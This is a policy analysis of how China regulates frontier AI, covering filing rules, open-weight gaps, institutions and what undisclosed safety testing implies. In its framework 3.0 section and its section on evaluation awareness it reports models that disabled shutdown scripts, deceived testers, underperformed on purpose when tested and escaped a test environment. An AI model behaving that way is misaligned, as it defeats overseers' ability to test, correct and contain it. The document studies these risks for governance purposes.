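It is unclear whether the Measures apply to sales to businesses. They cover services provided through a programming interface, but they don't define "the public". A Chinese company that gave a model only to 50 vetted firms, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could argue that it had no public service to file. It could also argue that a tool for finding software flaws has little to do with public opinion. The most dangerous models might then fall outside the procedure because they have few users or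 a narrow purpose.

The law is least clear on open weights, where it also matters most. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide services "through programmable interfaces and other means". A regulator could argue that a download is one of those other means. A developer could reply that it has only published a file, and that whoever runs it provides the service. The developer's reading fits the rest of the rules better, because they require a provider to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and handle complaints. A developer can't do this for a copy running on someone else's computer.

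Even for models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard relies on continued contact with the provider. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must receive updated keyword lists when it goes online. These requirements make sense for an assistant built into a phone, like three of the services filed in September and October, but they don't fit weights that anyone can copy.

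Since January 2023, older regulations on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, have required companies that supply the technology, as well as those that run the service, to file their algorithms if the public-opinion test is met. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes this duty. A regulator might try to apply it to a developer that publishes weights. But the duty is about public opinion, and filing an algorithm is no substitute for testing for dangerous capabilities.

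The filing system affects open models indirectly. A company that hosts a downloaded model for the Chinese public has to deal with the regulator, and under TC260-003, companies building on someone else's foundation model were to use one that had been filed. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open model therefore has a reason to file it. The system does not affect downloads abroad or private use within China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) makes the same distinction, describing Chinese rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in the country, especially on censorship and monitoring.

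### Other binding rules

China has no general AI law. Its legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and overseeing AI security, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The amendment gives regulators a stronger basis for new rules but doesn't specify which dangers a developer must test for.

The rules on labelling AI-generated content are much more specific, and regulators enforce them. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator penalised apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations in 2026. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), by the business adviser China Briefing, also identifies labelling as a main cause of that year's tougher enforcement. The penalties show that the regulator is willing to act against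 well-known products, but not that it would recognise a dangerous capability.

Ethics review can begin earlier than filing, because it applies to research. Under trial rules in force since December 2023, organisations must submit certain sensitive projects to an ethics committee, and some also need a second review by outside experts. The list for expert review includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A committee could in principle object to a project before anyone trained the model. But the committee usually belongs to the organisation doing the research, and the expert-review list has no category for models that are good at cyberattacks.

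China also adopted measures in 2026 on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, are covered mainly by guidance. A third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extends to agents and open-source models, according to Mills. The earlier editions were not binding.

Courts can act after harm has occurred. In an opinion on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court took a fault-based approach to generative AI software, under which a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its user. The standard is stricter for AI built into physical machines such as robots.

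This gives developers some reason to test their models, since a developer that skipped an obvious test would have trouble showing that it had taken care. The incentive is weakest for open-weight models. The victim of a cyberattack would have to trace the attack to a particular model and then show that its developer was at fault, though the developer may never have dealt with the attacker.

### Is the release gate already built?

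Some observers think China is well prepared for a model like Mythos. Hogue-Spears makes the best case for this view in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, arguing that Beijing has had a published procedure since 2023, while Washington had to improvise in June 2026. On this view, the procedure needs only a few additions: disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, stricter checks when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, and conditions on who may use the model. ChinaTalk made a similar comparison, noting that Beijing "already has a form to fill out".

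The authorities can already inspect a service, require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms, demand technical help, and suspend a service that breaks the rules. Article 16 of the Measures requires them to write rules for different types and grades of AI service, which could include a stricter grade for frontier models. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both signed the Measures, so the departments that handle cybercrime and oversee technology companies are already involved.

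Companies know the procedure, and it can be quick. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Measures took effect. China also has people who can test models for cyber skills. According to Zhang and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated 15 code-generating models in a November 2025 report and rated two as high risk. One of the institute's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

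The additions would be harder, though. Writing 2,000 questions about forbidden content takes staff time and knowledge of the rules. Testing whether a model can break into a defended network takes specialists, a realistic simulated network and a version of the model with its refusals removed. For biological weapons, the test materials are themselves dangerous. The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day, so it would need a separate process for the few models that need weeks of work.

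New criteria may also take time. TC260 took about four months to get from a first draft of TC260-003 to the final text. The national standard took about 18 months from its May 2024 draft to the date it took effect. If Chinese developers reach the level of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026, a new national standard would come too late for the first such model. Regulators would have to use a quicker technical document or tell companies directly what to do.

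There was little sign by mid-2026 that they were changing the tests in this direction. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July was aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, as Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported. Part of the reason may be that many Chinese experts consider the existing system fairly comprehensive already, an attitude described in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

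Open weights are a more basic problem, because better tests don't help if a developer can release a model without taking them. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to prefer monitored access over downloads for the most capable models, but concedes that releasing open weights would be "the hardest call", since it is China's most successful way of spreading its technology. Beijing could close the gap by requiring an assessment before a developer publishes the weights of any model above a certain capability, wherever the users are. That would be a much bigger change than adding a few lines to the form, because it would create a new duty with a different trigger.

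The claim is largely right about hosted services for the Chinese public. For these, the regulator has the legal power and a working procedure, and mainly lacks the right tests. But the claim is wrong about downloadable weights, at least according to the text of the published rules. Many of China's strongest models are released this way, so the exception covers much of what people outside China worry about.

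### How California and the EU differ

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Zhang and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The company must report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

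The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A company following it must write a safety framework before putting a model on the market, with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. The company must also report any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global revenue, according to the newsletter The AI Report.

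These laws address the dangers that the Chinese assessment leaves out. They also apply to the developer or the model, so a company can't avoid them by publishing the weights. But neither requires a regulator's approval before release, and both let the company set many of its own thresholds. A careless company could comply with California's law by publishing a weak framework and following it. China's regulator gets involved before a model reaches the public, but it doesn't ask about these dangers. A law that combined the two approaches would require tests for catastrophic harm and let someone outside the company stop the release if the results were bad.

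EU law also applies to Chinese developers that put models on the European market, and it requires them to appoint a representative there. A company in Hangzhou could therefore be required by EU law but not by Chinese law to assess the risk of cyberattack or loss of control before releasing a model. This requirement would be hard to enforce if the company had no business in Europe and had only posted the weights online.

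## Which Chinese institutions deal with catastrophic AI risk, and what power do they have?

The dangers missing from China's filing assessment appear in other official documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published in a new edition every September since 2024, covers them most fully. It has become more specific about catastrophic risk, but following it is voluntary. The regulators who can stop a release mostly check for other problems, and the experts who study catastrophic risk most closely don't have that power.

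### Three editions of the framework

TC260 released the first edition on 9 September 2024 at China Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The committee covered many ordinary problems, but also raised the possibility that AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and, in extreme scenarios, might develop self-awareness beyond human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens this edition to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

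*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the framework also covers "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself out of its developer's reach. The post compares this with Anthropic's safety policy, which covers help with weapons and AI that can do AI research on its own. Judging by these documents, Chinese officials and an American developer were worried about similar things.

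The 2025 edition was more detailed, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model can spread to products built on it. Its proposed remedy was limited to better assessment of how flaws spread.

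The committee proposed that developers remove sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from their training data. This is one of the few safeguards that would still help after a developer published a model's weights, although a determined user could train the missing knowledge back in. The committee also addressed loss of control, recommending that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

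The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It calls for vigilance in case AI advances at a speed or in a direction that people cannot foresee or control.

They also describe models that gain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, and hide what they can do. The examples, taken from industry reports, include models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The drafters name no companies, but the last example resembles the incident that contributed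 to OpenAI's training pause in August.

The drafters warn that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system, in the worst case causing widespread damage without warning. They also write that outsiders can't easily audit the protections on a closed model, while users can remove those on an open model and its developer can't fix every copy. Chinese regulators therefore almost certainly know about the main problem with open weights.

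The third edition of the framework still gives these institutions no new power to deal with catastrophic risk. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework "is not mandatory" but "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow. It therefore sets no binding threshold for the most capable models, and no test result under it would oblige a developer to hold one back. The drafters want to grade risks by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. But the first and third factors depend on what happens after release, so a developer can only estimate them beforehand.

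The framework also calls promoting innovation the "first priority". For catastrophic risk, it promises to "actively study" norms that countries could agree on. Its list of risks includes export controls by "individual countries", an obvious reference to American restrictions on chips. The framework is therefore a statement of Chinese policy as well as a technical guide.

Voluntary guidance in China can become rules. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first edition, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the second edition, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Guidance on weapons and loss of control has been slower to become rules. The national standard for filing took effect more than a year after the first edition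 and still omits both.

### Emergency plans and Xi Jinping's statements

China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to the LessWrong post. An AI *anquan* incident could be an attack on a power grid, but it could also be a data leak or a wave of fake videos, so the list is not enough to support the post's inference that Chinese officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. An emergency plan also mostly concerns what officials do after something goes wrong, and it gives nobody new authority over model releases.

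The Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024, at a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. The goal appeared in a passage that also dealt with pandemics and cybersecurity. But the official explanation of the goal mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. A provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* came closer to catastrophic risk by calling for research on "frontier safety technology".

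In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, listed his contribution among the conference's key safety updates. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Xi has called for managing AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks". Under TC260's similar headings, intrinsic risks are flaws in the technology itself, and derivative risks are wider effects on society, including escape from human control and damage to the environment and social norms. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include catastrophic risks, but it doesn't single them out.

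Xi was more direct at the White House on 24 September, when he urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). China's science ministry had already called for AI to always be kept under human control in its 2021 ethical norms. Xi's use of the phrase in Washington gave it more political weight, but did not commit China to any test or limit.

### Who can stop a release?

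The table sorts the main bodies by their published powers. It leaves out the party leadership, which can presumably overrule all of them.

| Power | Bodies | Work on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Can order a public AI service to stop | Cyberspace Administration of China, with the police and industry ministries in their own fields | The internet regulator guided the framework, but its filing assessment mostly covers content |
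| Write standards or build official tests | TC260; China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); the industry ministry's information security centre | TC260 wrote the framework; CAICT has begun testing for frontier risks |
| Advise or do research | China AI Safety and Development Association; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Some of China's most outspoken experts and best testing |

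The internet regulator matters most because it has both knowledge of the risks and the authority to act on them. It can suspend services, and it supervised the drafting of all three editions of the framework. For the third, TC260 brought in the regulator's data and technology centre along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Concordia AI reported in early September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. If Beijing decided to have models tested for dangerous capabilities before release, the internet regulator would be the natural body to require those tests.

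TC260 can't punish anyone, but the filing process relies on its standards. The committee now has an AI Safety Working Group, which *AI Safety in China #26* treats as a sign that AI safety has become a higher priority and that standards may come faster.

CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to the same issue. Yet in its 2025 report on AI safety, the subject of Ding's *ChinAI #343*, CAICT accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control and ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it did so because it thought the risk unlikely to materialise in the near term. CAICT made that judgement before the 2026 incidents that TC260 described in its third edition, and may have changed its mind since.

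The industry ministry is building a separate test. On 13 July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark, saying that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. According to Chen, the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will send models large numbers of automated inputs and try to jailbreak them, under human oversight.

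The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same totals as in the national standard for filing, which suggests the centre is working from the same list. If so, the benchmark will test more thoroughly for familiar harms and add little on weapons or cyberattacks. The centre presents the benchmark as a way to help industry comply with rules, and the announcement does not make a good score a condition of release.

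### The association and the research institutes

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China also attended. According to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then pressed for an equivalent. By late 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role.

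The resulting association, launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network, so the government did not have to choose between competing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and another research centre under the industry ministry. That last centre does little AI work and may have been included to represent industrial development. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear.

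The British and American institutes test models themselves, as the British one did with Fable 5. As of June 2025, the Chinese association showed few signs of doing this. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while its English name puts safety before development.

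Some members do test models separately. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities and helped write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, acts as a safety institute for the Beijing city government and appears to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese testing is sometimes unclear. Developers also have no published obligation to act on a worrying result from either institute.

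### What Chinese scientists and officials have said

Several people behind the association have spoken about extreme risk in terms as strong as any used in the West. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, told the 2024 conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua and an adviser to the Chinese cabinet, co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article warning of an irreversible loss of control over AI.

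Yao and another Tsinghua scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, have since turned to more immediate dangers. In April 2026 they met Western colleagues in London and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the statement's forecast that groups with limited technical skill could, within a year, have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They made this forecast less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

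Other leading scientists agree about the danger but disagree about how to respond. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of them, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen. Huang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but later argued for building better defences instead of slowing down. The academy has itself produced little safety research. Zhou, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and has funded work towards that goal.

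Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has long worried about whether people can control AI. In 2022 he said that people had "already lost control" of it while it was still rudimentary. He meant that its behaviour was hard to predict or explain. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

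Officials usually speak more generally. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security, and ChinaTechNews reports that the authorities see closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk. So an official can be alarmed by powerful AI mainly because a rival has it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which would explain why they write about loss of control but still reject proposals to slow down.

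### Growing concern, or words for foreigners?

One common reading is that Chinese leaders are increasingly worried about catastrophic risk and that their worry is starting to shape policy. Another is that the language is meant for foreigners, to win China a seat in international talks and make it look responsible.

The association fits the diplomatic reading well. It made its debut at a summit abroad, deals mainly with foreigners and does no testing. Singer and colleagues think its leading experts are sincere, but conclude that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a role in global discussions. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used earlier safety talks with the United States mainly to gather information, often sending diplomats without technical expertise. The framework also has a diplomatic side.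 TC260 publishes it in English, and the first edition, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025), includes a promise to share best practices worldwide.

But most of the evidence suggests that the framework is aimed mainly at people in China. TC260 releases it at a domestic event, and its main practical effect has been on Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer also judge that its primary audience is domestic. Chinese experts explain it to Chinese officials in similar terms. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in a commentary on the internet regulator's website, wrote that the second edition was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. Many of the scientists' warnings also come from Chinese-language speeches that nobody promoted abroad, so if some speakers want to look farsighted, they are trying to impress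 other Chinese people.

The events of 14 September 2026 are especially hard to explain as a show for foreigners. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman sharply rebuked Dario Amodei's essay on AI safety on the same day that TC260 released its warnings about self-improving and deceptive AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that the ministry called the idea of slowing down "fearmongering". A government that was only performing concern for foreigners would have sounded more worried abroad than at home, but that day China's government sounded more worried at home.

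The concern therefore looks real, at least among the experts who draft the documents and the regulators who supervise them. It is less certain how far up the hierarchy the concern extends, and so far it has changed what officials write more than what developers must do. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions. The third edition's "first priority" suggests this remains true.

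More statements won't settle the question, because we would expect them under either reading. A binding rule would be much more informative. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that concern is shaping policy and that the language is for show. They put the chance that China will require tests for dangerous capabilities within two years at 60% in the first case, but only 10% in the second. If China introduces the requirement in that time, the probability that concern is shaping policy rises from 50% to about 86%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 31%.

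The standard for grading risks, which TC260 began organising in 2025, is a good place to look for such a rule. The standard would matter a lot if its final text named cyberattack or biological weapons, set a capability level that triggered extra duties, and applied to open-weight models, but much less if it graded only chatbots and their content. Another sign would be the government paying an institute to test unreleased models and requiring companies to hand them over. The analyst quoted by Axios suggested watching whether China sends technical experts to talks with the United States.

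## What can be inferred from the safety results Chinese developers publish or withhold?

As long as no Chinese rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities, outsiders have to judge developers by what they do and publish voluntarily. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported finding published safety results for only 31 of the 857 releases by leading Chinese developers that it had reviewed. The developers may rarely test, or they may test and withhold the results. Determining which is true requires other evidence, some of it much more reliable than the rest.

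### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, based on both how hard each is to fake and how closely it bears on what a developer did.

| Evidence | How hard to fake | How closely it bears on conduct | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests anyone can repeat on downloaded weights | Very hard, because other testers can check | Shows what the developer released, but not what it did beforehand | Assuming the model behaves in use as it does in a test |
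| Enforcement records | Hard, because a named company bears the penalty | Closely, for the rule in question | Assuming a regulator that is strict about one harm is strict about others |
| Release decisions | Hard, because holding a model back costs money | Very closely | Assuming safety was the reason for a delay |
| Results for a specific model | Moderately hard, because the developer chooses what to report | Closely, if the tests came before launch | Taking the published results for all the results |
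| Company policies | Easy | Only as a promise | Treating the policy as binding |
| Official speeches | Easy | Loosely | Quoting only the speech that fits |
| Anonymous briefings | Very easy | Sometimes closely, since they can describe private tests | Counting several articles based on one source as several confirmations |

Repeatable tests are the best evidence because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can expose a false result. But models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no "evaluation awareness" to nearly the American level within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, so good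 behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be, though bad behaviour is still strong evidence.

Enforcement and release decisions rank high as evidence because someone loses something as a result, but it is easy to read too much into them. Examples are the Chinese penalties over AI labels and OpenAI's pause in September, when the company was also short of computing power.

Developers choose which safety results to publish for a specific model, and American companies are no exception. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI publishes excerpts from outside testers' reports in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests, and has the final say on what goes in. A reader who sees only the system card can't tell what OpenAI left out.

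Policies are weaker evidence still because a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a level of risk they had said must not be crossed. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Predictions of American conduct based on the earlier policies would have been wrong, and there's no reason to trust Chinese policies more.

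Speeches can be quoted to support different views of China's position. By September 2026, Xi Jinping had spoken about keeping AI under human control, and his foreign ministry had spoken of "fearmongering". Second-hand accounts of a government's view are even riskier to rely on. Lee reports that before that month's summit, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. This is evidence of Trump's position, but only weak evidence of Beijing's.

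### What SemiAnalysis counted

The firm reviewed releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. It counted only specific results for a named model as disclosure, not general statements about taking safety seriously. The results could cover harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story on the count.

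| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result matched to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result available only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Most of these figures come from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The 16 late results come from *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), published by the Russian security site SecurityLab. The rows don't quite add up, since nine and 16 make 25, six short of 31, and 31 and 813 make 844, 13 short of 857. Perhaps six results had no clear date and 13 releases had a disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to one model, but neither press account explains the gaps.

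The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. A late result can still lead a developer to add guardrails to a hosted service, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release open weights.

Of the nine results published by launch, only four described how safely the model behaved. SemiAnalysis found tests of cyberattack or biological capability in only three documents, and SecurityLab reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities.

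Journalists have misread these numbers. *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke's (2026) Bloomberg column, said that only 3.6% of the releases were "accompanied by" a published safety report, but that figure includes results published at any time. Only 1.1% of the releases had a result by launch. The Russian headlines went further, in opposite directions. ПРАЙМ's said that Chinese AI giants were hiding the truth about safety tests, which implies that they had run the tests, while SecurityLab's said that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which implies that they hadn't. The count supports neither, because SemiAnalysis looked only for published results and companies could have tested privately.

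### What counts as a release

The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or one every three weeks for more than five and a half years. No company builds a major new model that often, so the total must include many minor versions, such as updates and smaller sizes of the same model.

Counting by model family instead of by release can change the percentage a lot. Suppose a developer releases one model in eight sizes, tests only the largest and publishes the results. It has disclosed results for 12.5% of its releases but for its only model family. If the 857 releases belonged to 200 families, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, the share with results would be 15.5% instead of 3.6%. If the 31 results were concentrated in ten families, the share would be 5%. These family counts are invented to illustrate that the headline figure could be several times higher under an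 equally reasonable method and still be low.

Leaving out every minor version would also be a mistake. A version trained further on computer code may be better at cyberattacks than the original model, and tests of the original would not show this.

The age of the models can't explain much of the result, even though the count includes models from 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety reports. SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and only became common from late 2024. The figure for all releases was 94.9%.

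SemiAnalysis apparently did not count American developers in the same way, since the press accounts give no matching percentage for them. American companies also release small models and frequent updates, often without a new safety report, so their percentage would be well below 100% too. It would also depend on which companies were included. In summer 2025, only three of seven leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The other four included Meta and xAI, which are both American.

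SemiAnalysis also found that, by mid-September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests covering cyberattack, biological risk and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish such reports. This is better evidence of a difference between the leading companies in the two countries than the 3.6%, because it compares like with like among the models that matter most and doesn't depend on how anyone counts releases.

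### How much silence proves

A published result shows that a developer ran a test. Silence is harder to interpret, because developers that test may also publish nothing. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence suggests that a developer did not test. It is the probability of silence if the developer did not test, divided by the probability of silence if it did. Multiplying the prior odds that the developer did not test by this ratio gives the new odds.

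Suppose a developer has published no safety test results for a model, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities before release. If the developer ran no tests, it had no results to publish, so the probability of its publishing nothing is 1.

If 90% of developers that test would publish nothing, a developer's silence is almost no evidence about whether it tested. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 1, or 0.9, so the odds that the developer tested fall from 1:1 to 0.9:1, and the probability falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or 47%.

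If only 20% of developers that test would publish nothing, silence is strong evidence that a developer didn't test. The ratio is 0.2, so the odds that it tested fall to 0.2:1 and the probability to 0.2/1.2, or 17%.

The starting point matters too. This table gives the probability that a silent developer tested, for different starting points and different habits among developers that test:

| Starting probability of testing | 90% of testers stay silent | 60% stay silent | 20% stay silent |
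|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 71% | 44% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 17% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 5% |

If a company simply doesn't publish safety results, its tenth silent release adds almost no evidence beyond its first. Applying a ratio of 0.9 to each of ten such releases would therefore overstate the evidence, because the ratios would multiply to about 0.35 and cut a 50% chance to 26%. The 813 releases without disclosure are closer to nine pieces of evidence, one for each company's habits, than to 813.

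Withholding results can also be a clue to what the tests found, so a report of private testing isn't wholly reassuring. Suppose half of all tests find something worrying, and developers publish 60% of their clean results but only 10% of their worrying ones. If a developer is known to have tested but publishes nothing, the chance that it found something worrying rises from 50% to 69%.

### Do Chinese developers test without publishing?

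Most Chinese developers that test for forbidden or offensive content clearly keep the results private. The filing procedure requires these tests, and companies give the results to the regulator in confidence. More than 1,200 services have been filed, but developers have published results for only 31 model releases, though the two counts aren't directly comparable. SemiAnalysis would have counted published results on toxicity or refusals, so many of the 813 releases it lists as having no published safety results probably did go through some testing of this kind.

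The best-known evidence of private testing for dangerous capabilities, which the filing procedure does not cover, is a September 2025 report about DeepSeek. The *South China Morning Post*, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had tested its models for "frontier risks" but had not published the results.

An anonymous report like this is the weakest kind of evidence, but it still makes it more likely that DeepSeek ran such tests. Suppose the report was four times as likely to appear if DeepSeek had run them as if it hadn't. A reader who put the chance of testing at 47% after considering DeepSeek's silence would then raise it to 78%. The reader still wouldn't know how hard the testers tried or whether a bad result could have stopped a release.

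Outside organisations also run some safety tests. The Chinese benchmarking group SuperCLUE published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, and CAICT followed in April 2024, with model developers taking part. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* recounts these projects and examines whether the organisers kept them going. CAICT, at least, has since started a new round, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer may therefore have had a model tested even if it has published no results of its own.

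Of the 25 results that SemiAnalysis could apparently date, 16 (64%) came after release, so silence at launch isn't always permanent. Anyone judging those 16 models on launch day would have seen no results for them. It's unclear whether the developers already had the results at launch or ran the tests later. But a lack of results is more suspicious a year after release than a month after.

Other evidence suggests that the tests often weren't done. Z.ai had an unusually good opportunity to describe any private testing when it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked about outside tests before release and about safety practices generally. Reviewers who saw its answers still gave it an F for risk assessment. They might have marked down tests they considered weak, but a company with a serious private testing programme would probably have received a better grade.

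Z.ai also reported no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted this when it ran its own tests, and concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. Whether or not Z.ai had tested for these capabilities privately, the lack of published results did not mean that the model lacked them.

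### Why a Chinese company might keep quiet

Chinese developers may have several reasons for not publishing safety results. The simplest is that Chinese law doesn't require them to. Preparing a public report takes staff time, and publishing it doesn't count toward a company's legal obligations in China.

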